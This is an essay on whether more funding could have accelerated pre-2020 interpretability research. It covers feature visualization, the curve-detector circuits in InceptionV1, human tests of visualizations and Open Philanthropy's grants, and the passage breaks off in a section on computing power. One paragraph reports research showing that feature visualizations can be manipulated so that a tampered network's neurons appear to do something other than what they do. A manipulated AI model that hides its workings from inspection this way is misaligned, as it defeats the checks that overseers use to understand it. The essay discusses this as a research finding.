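# Whether more money could have accelerated interpretability research before 2020

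## What was interpretability research before 2020, and what would speeding it up mean?

Interpretability is research into what a trained neural network computes internally. The best-known work before 2020 was on networks that classify images. A small group of researchers, mostly at Google Brain and later at OpenAI, first learned to make pictures of what individual units respond to, and then to read simple algorithms from the weights that connect the units. This second activity, an attempt to reverse-engineer a network into steps a person can follow, is now called mechanistic interpretability. The question is whether more money would have produced these results earlier.

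People ask this question partly because they think time is short. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that interpretability is in a race with the growing power of AI models. He would bet on it reliably diagnosing problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he worries that AI equal to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those timelines, a head start of two or three years would matter a great deal.

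People also disagree about how much funders' beliefs about AI affected their grants. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI and whose own institute looked to the foundation for grants, criticized it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He claimed that it expected human-level AI to be about thirty years away, put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or lower, and let those beliefs control its spending until ChatGPT appeared. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley center that the foundation funded, replied that this was a fair summary of its beliefs around 2020 but that they made little difference to grants for technical research. The researcher argued that grantmakers almost always want to act on the scenarios in which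 AI comes soon and the danger is high, because those are the easiest to influence.

That exchange is about what a funder believed and doesn't settle what extra grants would have achieved. Interpretability is a useful test case for that question because the group was small, its papers are dated, and at least one leading AI company later made the subject a central part of its research.

### Networks, neurons and weights

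A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, or neurons, that sit in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols, neuron *j* computes

aⱼ = max(0, w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + … + bⱼ)

The *a*'s are activations: how strongly each neuron fires on the input at hand. They change with every image. The *w*'s are weights, and they stay the same from image to image once training is over. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, a negative weight that it inhibits it. (The *b* is a constant that shifts the threshold.)

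Engineers train a neural network by showing it millions of examples and gradually adjusting its weights until it gives the classifications they want (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, *Inceptionism*, 2015). This produces a working network but no explanation of how it works. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares understanding such a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

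In an image classifier, the first layer holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the last gives a probability for each class of object. Interpretability researchers want to understand the layers in between, called hidden layers. Early hidden layers tend to respond to edges and corners, middle ones to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and late ones to entire buildings or trees.

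A convolutional network runs the same neurons on every patch of an image, so the same curve detector works in the top left corner and the bottom right. The network most studied in this period, Google's InceptionV1, is a convolutional network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet contest, a standard competition in image recognition. It has about 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they were still investigating why. Results from InceptionV1 may therefore make networks in general look easier to understand than they are.

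The transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, underlies today's large language models. It works on a sequence instead of a grid of pixels. A transformer language model cuts text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. Each layer then mixes information between positions in the text, a step known as attention, and processes every position separately. Researchers can naturally use pictures to show what an image network has learned, but they have no equally convenient way to show what a network trained on text has learned.

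### From activation maximization to circuits

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces the basic technique back to 2009, before the group that made it famous existed. The main dates are listed below.

- 2009: Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization, which means adjusting an input until a chosen unit fires strongly.
- June and July 2015: Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google published dream-like images made by a related method, and two weeks later released the code as *DeepDream*. Chris Olah, the central figure in what followed, was then an intern.
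- 20 March 2017: Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, announced an online journal of that name for clear, interactive explanations of machine learning.
- 7 November 2017: *Feature Visualization* appeared there, with simple methods for making clean images of what a neuron responds to.
- 6 March 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined such images with estimates of how much each neuron contributes to a decision.
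- 6 March 2019: Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, drew a map of what InceptionV1 represents, using activations from a million images.
- 10 March 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles on the features inside InceptionV1 and the weights that connect them.

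Most of this work was part of one project. In a blog post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe the articles of 2017 and 2018 as a continuation of the research behind DeepDream.

The last date on the list is a publication date, and the work was done earlier. *Zoom In* reports thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Before the thread opened, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up his conversations with Olah in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which already mentions a circuit that Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI had found. In that circuit, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merges the two. An estimate of how much sooner the Circuits results could have come should start from when the team found them.

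The six years between 2009 and DeepDream look like a delay that money might have shortened. I doubt that much of it was.

*Feature Visualization* gives a lineage of ten works, eight of them from 2015 and 2016, which suggests that several groups began work at about the same time, once there were networks worth studying. Hubinger reports Olah's observation that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an older classifier. If that is right, a well-funded lab in 2010 would have had the method but no good model to study, and serious work could hardly have started much before 2014.

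### Money, people or ideas

Research needs money, people who can do it, and ideas about what to do. The binding constraint is whichever of these would have sped up the work if there had been more of it, while more of the others would have changed little. A shortage of each leaves different evidence.

If money was short, there should be proposals that funders turned down, researchers who wanted to do this work but took other jobs for lack of a salary, or experiments that waited for computers. Unfilled jobs and cheap experiments would be evidence against a shortage. Hubinger gives some evidence against one. He reports that Olah thought interpretability suited researchers without much computing power, and that neuroscientists and systems biologists who switched to it would be able to get funding. This is an insider's judgment, but it is secondhand and was part of a pitch to recruits. OpenAI's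 announcement of the activation atlases, which Olah and Schubert wrote, ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. Companies add such lines to many announcements, so this is weak evidence of how many jobs there were.

If there was a shortage of people, we would expect to find unfilled posts, funders with money but few applicants worth backing, and easy results that nobody had time to pursue. Olah did believe that many easy results remained. But capable people might also have existed and chosen other work. Carter and Olah complained in 2017 that work of this kind often did not count as a real academic contribution because no journal or conference would publish it, and Hubinger adds that hiring and tenure in machine learning depended mostly on papers that beat a benchmark. A grant can pay a salary for a year or two, but it does much less for someone who needs a permanent university post afterwards.

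Funders need staff as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited its spending in this area, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. His account shows how a foundation can have money it is unable to spend well, though he was writing about a later period, so it is not conclusive evidence about 2017.

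When a group has enough staff and money but stays stuck at one obstacle, then moves quickly once somebody finds a way round it, that is a sign that it lacked ideas. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are an obvious candidate for such an obstacle. *Feature Visualization* showed a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and admitted to having almost no clue how to select more meaningful combinations of neurons. More than two years later, *Zoom In* treated polysemantic neurons as a major challenge. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine one by one. Amodei says that the same difficulty blocked progress on language models for a while, until researchers applied sparse autoencoders, a technique that already existed in signal processing. This complicates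 the case, since a field may lack an idea because nobody has invented it yet or because too few people are searching for it.

Money, people and ideas each help produce the others, so adding more of one can help even when another is scarcer. Money can bring people into the field, but only after a delay, because they have to hear of it, train in it and find a supervisor or an employer. People find ideas, sometimes through patience. The Clarity team, for example, did not expect to find neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and understood them only after initial confusion. Good ideas attract more people and more money.

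*Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that early grants have little long-run effect unless the research community grows, in which case most of their effect comes through the larger community that follows. On this view, a grant in 2016 might have produced few papers by 2018 and still have mattered a good deal by 2021.

The answer can therefore depend on the period. Suppose a laboratory in 2018 had a budget for five more interpretability researchers but could find only one. Doubling its budget that year would have done nothing, but fellowships in 2014 might have trained the other four. A shortage of people to hire doesn't, by itself, show that funders had spent enough earlier. It doesn't show that they had spent too little either, because someone would have had to know in 2014 what to train those people in. Open Philanthropy, the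 funder that critics have in mind, was also new to the work. It launched in 2014, and Alexander Berger (2025) writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it spent its first decade learning and building a staff that could deploy billions of dollars effectively.

### Same results sooner, or useful results sooner

Speeding up interpretability can mean getting the same results earlier. For example, the Circuits thread might have started in 2018 instead of 2020 and described the same curve detectors and dog-head detectors. More staff could plausibly have helped, since much of the work was examining neurons one by one.

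Speeding up interpretability research can also mean getting results that are useful for today's models, which are mostly transformers, at an earlier date. Starting the Circuits thread earlier would help with this only through the concepts (such as features and circuits), software, research habits, and trained people that carry over to those models. *Zoom In* gives some reason for hope because it claims universality, meaning that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. However, it labels the claim speculative, and its evidence came from image networks.

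Extra money could have sped up research on language models without speeding up research on image networks, or the reverse. Transformers existed from 2017, so a funder could in principle have paid someone to study small language models in 2018 and skipped much of the work on images. But by Amodei's account, he and Olah turned to language when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and developed some of the basic mathematics in 2021. If extra money had brought the Circuits thread forward by two years without making anyone turn to language sooner, research on image networks would have gained two years, but research on language models might have gained almost nothing.

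## What did the work on image networks find, and how solid was it?

Getting the results on image networks two years earlier would have been worth little if they were wrong. By early 2021 Olah and his collaborators had a method for making pictures of what a neuron responds to, and a detailed account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Other researchers tested the pictures on people and found them less informative than ordinary photographs. The account of the curve detectors is based on much more evidence than pictures, but it covers a very small part of one network.

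### Growing a picture from noise

Engineers train a network by holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights. Feature visualization does the opposite. The weights stay fixed and the researcher adjusts the image:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activation of the chosen neuron.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel's value rose slightly.
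4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 2. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 rounds for each picture.

In symbols, the researcher wants the image *x* that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the image x, usually averaged over all the patches where the neuron is applied. R(x) penalizes images that look unnatural, and λ is the weight of that penalty. Each round replaces x with x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)], where ∇ is the gradient and η is the step size.

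A researcher could instead search a collection of photographs for the ones that make the neuron fire most. But features often occur together in photographs, so a neuron that fires for pictures of clocks may be responding to clocks, to round rims or to numerals. An image optimized from noise contains what the optimization added to make the neuron fire, so it helps separate the features that cause the firing from those that only appear alongside them.

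Without a penalty or some other restraint, the procedure produces fine, meaningless noise to which the neuron responds very strongly. *Feature Visualization* reports that nobody fully understood why, but it identifies one important cause. Many layers shrink the image, either by moving their filters more than one pixel at a time or by pooling small blocks of values into one. Some pixels then influence the result more than their neighbors, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Thousands of small steps along that gradient build the pattern into the image. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them.

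Researchers found several ways to suppress the noise. A frequency penalty targets it directly. One simple version adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels *p* and *q*:

R(x) = Σ (xₚ − x_q)²

Noise has large differences everywhere, so it incurs a heavy penalty. Unfortunately, so do sharp edges, and many neurons really do respond to edges.

Random transformations are also very effective, even when they are small. In *Feature Visualization*, before each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that excites a neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place doesn't survive these changes, but a recognizable shape such as a dog's ear does.

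Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and a Fourier parameterization lets the program adjust the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. Broad waves carry much more of the energy in a normal photograph than fine ones. The program rescales the waves to even this out, so a step of a given size changes the broad patterns much more than the fine ones. It also removes the usual correlations between red, green and blue. These changes don't move the peaks of the function the researcher wants to maximize, but they change the path the program takes. The resulting pictures looked much better and formed faster. The article could not settle whether the new path only saves time or also leads to different peaks.

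These choices affect how much to trust the pictures. With too few constraints, the result is noise. At the other extreme, a researcher can add a second model that has learned what photographs look like and get almost photographic images, but then it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

A single picture can also give too narrow an impression. One InceptionV1 neuron produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, by adding the term

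−Σ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ)

for every pair of pictures *i* and *j*. Each G is a table of how strongly pairs of neurons fire together in one picture, so two pictures with the same textures get a high cosine and lower the score. Some of the new pictures had no eyes. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and the photographs that excited it included a spoon whose color and texture resembled a dog's coat.

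### From single neurons to decisions and maps

A picture of what one neuron detects does not explain why a network classified a photograph as it did. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed this with attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to the classification. For a photograph of a dog, a reader can see that the network detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever."

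The researchers released their software, Lucid, along with notebooks that ran in a web browser and needed no setup. From March 2018, anyone with an internet connection could reproduce the pictures, so equipment was not much of a barrier to this kind of work.

The activation atlases of 2019 addressed another limitation, that separate pictures of 10,000 neurons don't show which neurons fire together. To make an atlas, the researchers took a layer's activations, placed similar ones close together on a flat map, averaged the ones in each small region, and drew a feature visualization of each average. An atlas doesn't explain how the network's weights produce those activations, a question that became the subject of the Circuits thread.

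### How InceptionV1 detects a curve

The best-understood circuit from this period involves ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron fires for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together they cover most orientations. The network learned to detect curves even though its training rewarded only correct labels for whole images, such as breeds of dog.

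The layer before contains simpler curve detectors and line detectors. The activation of a mixed3b neuron at position *p* is

a(p) = max(0, b + Σᵢ Σ_d wᵢ(d) · aᵢ(p + d))

This is the ordinary formula for a neuron, with positions added. The index *i* runs over the neurons in the earlier layer, and *d* runs over a five-by-five grid of nearby positions. Each pair of neurons therefore has 25 weights, which a researcher can draw as a small picture.

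Olah and colleagues drew these pictures and could interpret them. When an earlier detector has the same orientation as the later one, its positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore fires most when the earlier detector fires at many points along that arc. When the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the later neuron. The weights for the next curve detector in the family look much the same, only rotated, so explaining one detector explains much about all ten.

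This description simplifies a little. InceptionV1 splits the calculation into two stages, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores a cutoff at zero between the stages. They also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

They gave seven reasons to think that the neurons really detect curves:

- Images optimized to excite the neurons contain curves.
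- The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected orientation. Photographs that excite them moderately tend to contain less perfect or slightly tilted curves.
- They fire for computer-drawn curves at the right orientation, and do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a photograph rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
- The weights leading into the neurons amount to a readable method for detecting curves.
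- Later neurons that draw on them respond to things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
- Weights that a person wrote by hand, following the same method, produce neurons that behave in much the same way.

Only the first of these is a feature visualization, but nobody can interpret the weights without first knowing what the earlier neurons respond to.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined one of the ten neurons especially closely. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His labels matched the activations well. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve facing the right way.

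The weaker activations are harder to interpret. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases and rarely fires strongly, so most of the images that Cammarata labeled as curves fell in the range where it fired weakly or not at all. The article attributes this at least partly to labeling errors and to how rare clear curves are. It reports that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output when each activation is weighted by its size and frequency. It does not include a precision-recall curve, the standard way to show how often a detector is right and how many cases it misses.

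The other 45% is a large share to attribute to mistakes and noise. The article offers evidence that many of the supposedly unrelated images contain faint curves that Cammarata missed. But the researchers revealed those curves by making feature visualizations of whatever had activated the neuron, so this argument partly depends on the method whose reliability is in question.

Drawn curves gave a cleaner test because the researchers could control their shape exactly. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But changes in a curve that a person can barely see could move the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is therefore a good description of what the neuron usually does, but it may not hold for every image.

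The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit by hand. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a set of conference slides, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-made neurons with the learned ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-made version handled varied colors and textures less well.

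This is strong evidence because a serious misreading of the mechanism would probably have produced a network that didn't work. It shows that the method the researchers described is enough to detect curves, but InceptionV1 may also do something else with its small, unexplained weights.

The work took a long time. Olah noticed in mid-2018 that the curve neurons formed a family, and *Curve Circuits* came out in January 2021. The team expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it, although *Curve Detectors* says they grasped the basics at first glance. Much of the work was checking and documenting something the team already believed.

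Even then, researchers had explained little of the network. In 2021 Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million. In his slides, he counted a much larger share of the individual neurons as well understood, about 3,000 of roughly 10,000, including about 80% of those in the early layers. But he wrote that no one yet understood any non-trivial network as a whole.

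### Three claims, and the neurons that did not fit

*Zoom In* used examples like the curve detectors to support three general claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, and that people can study and understand them. A feature here is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and it can be a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

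The evidence for these claims was uneven. The curve detectors are good evidence that some understandable features and circuits exist, but this is a weaker claim than that networks consist of them. To support universality, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (neurons that compare fine and coarse detail) in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, four image classifiers with different designs. They also found some of these low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal." Showing universality properly would have required comparing whole circuits across many networks, which they had not yet done.

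Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, remained the main obstacle. The researchers generated different pictures for one neuron and found that it responded to cats, foxes and cars. The pictures showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars as separate things, so *Zoom In* rejects the idea that the neuron responds to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

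One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, using windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this clean signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so the mixing can't simply be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network mixes the signals to save neurons, and called this superposition.

Defining features as directions left room for a solution, since a clean feature might exist as a combination of neurons even where no single neuron is clean. But there are endless combinations. *Feature Visualization* tested random directions, which often seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons did. Random testing gave no way to find the right directions.

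Later work on the curve detectors showed how much inspecting single neurons could miss. *Zoom In* had described the family as covering every orientation, while *Curve Detectors* acknowledged some gaps that other neurons helped to fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding meaningful directions in a network's activations, and reported additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. It also found that some previously uninterpretable neurons help to represent understandable features. These results support the idea that the network represents curves as a family, but they also mean that the 2020 catalog was incomplete even for the neurons the team had studied most.

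### Testing the pictures on people

People can find a picture convincing without learning much from it, so a better test is whether it helps them predict what a neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on neurons inside a network, almost three years after *Feature Visualization* appeared.

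They showed each participant reference images for one InceptionV1 neuron. In the main version, nine images excited the neuron strongly and nine excited it as little as possible. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were feature visualizations in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

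| Reference images | Correct with visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Participants with no reference images did little better than chance, so the visualizations did help, but the photographs helped more in every version. In the first experiment, people who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Expertise made no significant difference, so the photographs' advantage was not simply due to a lack of training in using the visualizations.

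Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked neurons with random ones and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference. This result favors Olah's group, because critics had suspected that published visualizations came from unusually tidy neurons.

The test arguably gave photographs an unfair advantage, since participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer if the aim is prediction. It is less convincing if the aim is to find out which part of a photograph makes a neuron fire, because the experiment didn't measure whether participants had identified that part. A participant could choose correctly by matching clocks with clocks even if the neuron responds only to their curved rims.

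The test was also easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later ran a harder version on two networks, using photographs that produced less extreme activations. Moving only to the 99th percentile of activations made accuracy fall steeply when the references were photographs, and brought it close to chance when they were visualizations. People had learned something about what excites a neuron most, but rather little about how it responds to other images.

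The researchers ran this larger study mainly to find out whether newer image networks are easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, they picked 84 units at random and recruited at least 63 online workers who passed attention checks, so that 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 met all their quality standards.

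No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1. With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. The two newest designs, one of them a vision transformer, scored lower than InceptionV1. Networks that classified images more accurately did not have more understandable units.

The methods may explain part of this result. Researchers had developed feature visualization mostly on InceptionV1, and although Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the main settings for other networks, they could not revisit every choice. They also tested units one at a time, so if a newer network stores features in combinations of units, people could fail at the task even if the features themselves are understandable. Still, the study is evidence against the hope that individual units would become easier to understand simply because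 networks got bigger and better.

Tests like these were not expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's units, about 7,000 by their count, would cost around $25,000. The first experiment by Borowski and colleagues needed ten people. A shortage of money can hardly explain why nobody ran such tests in 2018. Olah offers a more plausible explanation in his slides, where he observes that machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what neurons represent.

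Robert Geirhos and colleagues raised a different problem in 2023. They showed, as Zimmermann and colleagues summarize it, that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and might mislead. An optimized image looks unlike any photograph, so a neuron's response to it need not reveal much about its response to photographs. Someone who controls a network could exploit this to make a neuron's visualization show one thing while the neuron responds to another in normal use. Nobody had any reason to do this to InceptionV1, so the problem does little to weaken the Circuits results, but it would matter a great deal to someone inspecting a network that might have been tampered with.

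### The picture as a variable name

The best defense of the Circuits work is that it never relied on visualizations alone. Olah explained their role in his 2020 slides, before any of these tests appeared, by comparing an unexplained network to a computer program in which nobody knows what the variables stand for. The team used visualizations as "variable names," because a small picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than the label 4b:409. Programmers don't expect a variable's name to predict everything the program will do with it, so they read the code, which in a neural network is the weights.

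On this view, it doesn't matter very much that photographs beat visualizations by ten percentage points, because the team looked at photographs too. Anyone can also test the predictions of the claims about circuits by changing the weights. For example, when the researchers removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. At least one easily understood unit was therefore important, which helps to answer a suggestion by Morcos and colleagues (2018), which Borowski and colleagues mention, that such units are less important to a network than others.

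But the defense works only if researchers have named the neurons correctly. Olah's method is to understand the neurons correctly first, then the weights that connect them. A positive weight from neuron A to neuron B means "windows are evidence for cars" only if A detects windows and B detects cars. If A also detects something the researcher hasn't noticed, the researcher will misread every weight attached to it, and the resulting explanation may still sound sensible.

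Researchers spent months on checks of the curve detectors that could have exposed such a mistake, but few other neurons got that much attention. *Curve Detectors* argues that a researcher can usually understand the main function of a family of neurons at a glance, from its visualizations and the photographs that excite it most. Zimmermann and colleagues gave their participants the same two kinds of image, and the participants did much worse once the neuron's response was less than extreme.

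## Who paid for the work, and did anything go unfunded?

When researchers spend months checking ten neurons, the main expense is their salaries, and Google and OpenAI paid most of these until the end of 2020. Philanthropists had enough money to fund a second team of the same size. The largest of them spent it on other things and has since said that it supported technical AI safety too slowly, though it was referring mainly to later years. It is harder to establish whether anyone who wanted to study the insides of networks gave up for lack of a grant.

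### What the team cost

Olah's career, summarized at the start of 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, shows where the money came from. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, a private $100,000 award that encourages gifted young people to go into research or business instead of university. He later spent four years at Google Brain, and then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020. He has no degree, so he would have been ineligible for most grants for young scientists. The fellowship is a case of a donor backing the right person several years early, though it wasn't for interpretability and nobody can say whether he would have reached Google without it.

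OpenAI's funding was partly philanthropic and partly commercial. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so donors paid its first researchers, and it took on investors later.

A rough estimate of the team's cost depends on an assumed number of people and an assumed cost per person. The main articles from 2017 to 2020 each have between three and seven authors, and probably not all of them worked on interpretability full-time. The cost per person in the table is a guess that covers pay, benefits, office space and computers.

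| Estimate | Full-time people | Cost per person per year | Cost of the team per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Middle | 7 | $500,000 | $3.5 million |
| High | 10 | $1 million | $10 million |

The cost per person is the less certain of the two, and today's pay would be a poor guide to it. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some of the people his foundation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at the big AI companies.

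Even $10 million a year was a trivial sum for Google. The size of its interpretability team depended on how many researchers the managers wanted and could find, and a foundation could hardly have changed that by offering money. A grant could have done more elsewhere, by paying for a second group at a university or nonprofit, or for extra posts at OpenAI reserved for interpretability.

### What philanthropists gave

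Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risks in 2015. Other grantmakers almost entirely neglected the subject at the time, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). A researcher Open Philanthropy turned down therefore had few other foundations to ask.

In 2016 the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority that year. He called it a larger bet than the foundation was making on any other cause, but "not necessarily in terms of funding." The sums were still modest that autumn. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, put the total so far at about $7.5 million, including $5.5 million to launch CHAI, the Berkeley center led by Stuart Russell.

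In March 2017, the foundation recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. One year's $10 million would have covered the high estimate for an interpretability team, or almost three times the middle estimate.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support rather than funding for interpretability or any other particular research. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research. The foundation instead proposed giving general support and having Karnofsky join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee the organization's work on safety and governance. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from the work the money paid for.

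This is the closest thing on record to a funder turning a request for research money into something else. It probably had little to do with interpretability, since Olah was still at Google, but the foundation's reasoning would have applied to interpretability too. The foundation found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought a close relationship with a leading laboratory would prepare it for many possible futures. It considered this much more likely to have the impact it wanted than "supporting any particular line of research." Much of its other AI spending was similarly meant to build a general field and culture that could react to whatever happened.

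That policy is defensible for a funder who doesn't know which research will matter, but it rules out, or at least gives low priority to, the kind of grant that would have sped up interpretability most directly.

Open Philanthropy had good connections to people who knew the subject. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisors and had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Olah and others in 2016. He also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant page discloses all three of Amodei's connections to the foundation. They raise an obvious question about conflicts of interest, but they also make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy passed over interpretability because it had never heard of it.

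Some of the $30 million may have reached Olah's team anyway, because the three years of the grant overlapped with his time at OpenAI. No one can trace it, because general support goes into a common budget. There are several reasons to think OpenAI would have hired as many people without the grant. The foundation noted in 2017 that OpenAI had significant income from other sources. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online discussion, described the attitude of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, as an invitation to join in with "no worries if not." Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained social approval from the deal. The foundation's statement is the best of this evidence, since Hoffman was a critic guessing at motives and the comment is a later recollection.

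By Hoffman's count, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, Open Philanthropy had given less than $60 million in total to AI safety by April 2017.

Later that year it promised $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, which mostly did mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 a year earlier despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, according to the foundation's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). It had doubted the approach and found the technical quality hard to judge.

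Compared with these grants, interpretability research looks affordable. At the middle estimate, a second team working from 2018 to 2020 would have cost $10.5 million, almost three times what MIRI got in 2017 and about a third of what OpenAI got.

Open Philanthropy also made much smaller grants to bring people into the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to students connected with Stanford who wanted to spend a summer training software engineers to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving reports that this project became MATS, which began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. Berger lists interpretability among the subjects to which graduates of MATS and similar programs have contributed. At the middle estimate, $250,000 would have paid for one researcher for six months. However, a foundation looking back over ten years picks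 out the small grants that grew. This one also came too late to affect any result before 2020.

None of the grants described so far went mainly to interpretability. The large ones show Open Philanthropy's priorities, but smaller interpretability grants may have existed, since a foundation can support a professor or a doctoral student for a small fraction of these sums. Settling the question would require a year-by-year check of Open Philanthropy's grants database and the research topics of the doctoral students in its AI fellowship program.

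Figures for longer periods are less useful. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, repeats an estimate from the forum LessWrong that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024, around 12% of all its giving. That averages $42 million a year, which is a bad guide to 2018 or 2019 if spending grew over the period. Definitions of AI safety spending also vary widely. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024 alone, half of that eight-year total, for a category that also includes security, recruitment and training.

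### Whether the researchers needed more computers

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to have delayed experiments on image networks. InceptionV1, for example, has only 6.8 million parameters, which take up about 27 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly as much as ten photographs from a phone.

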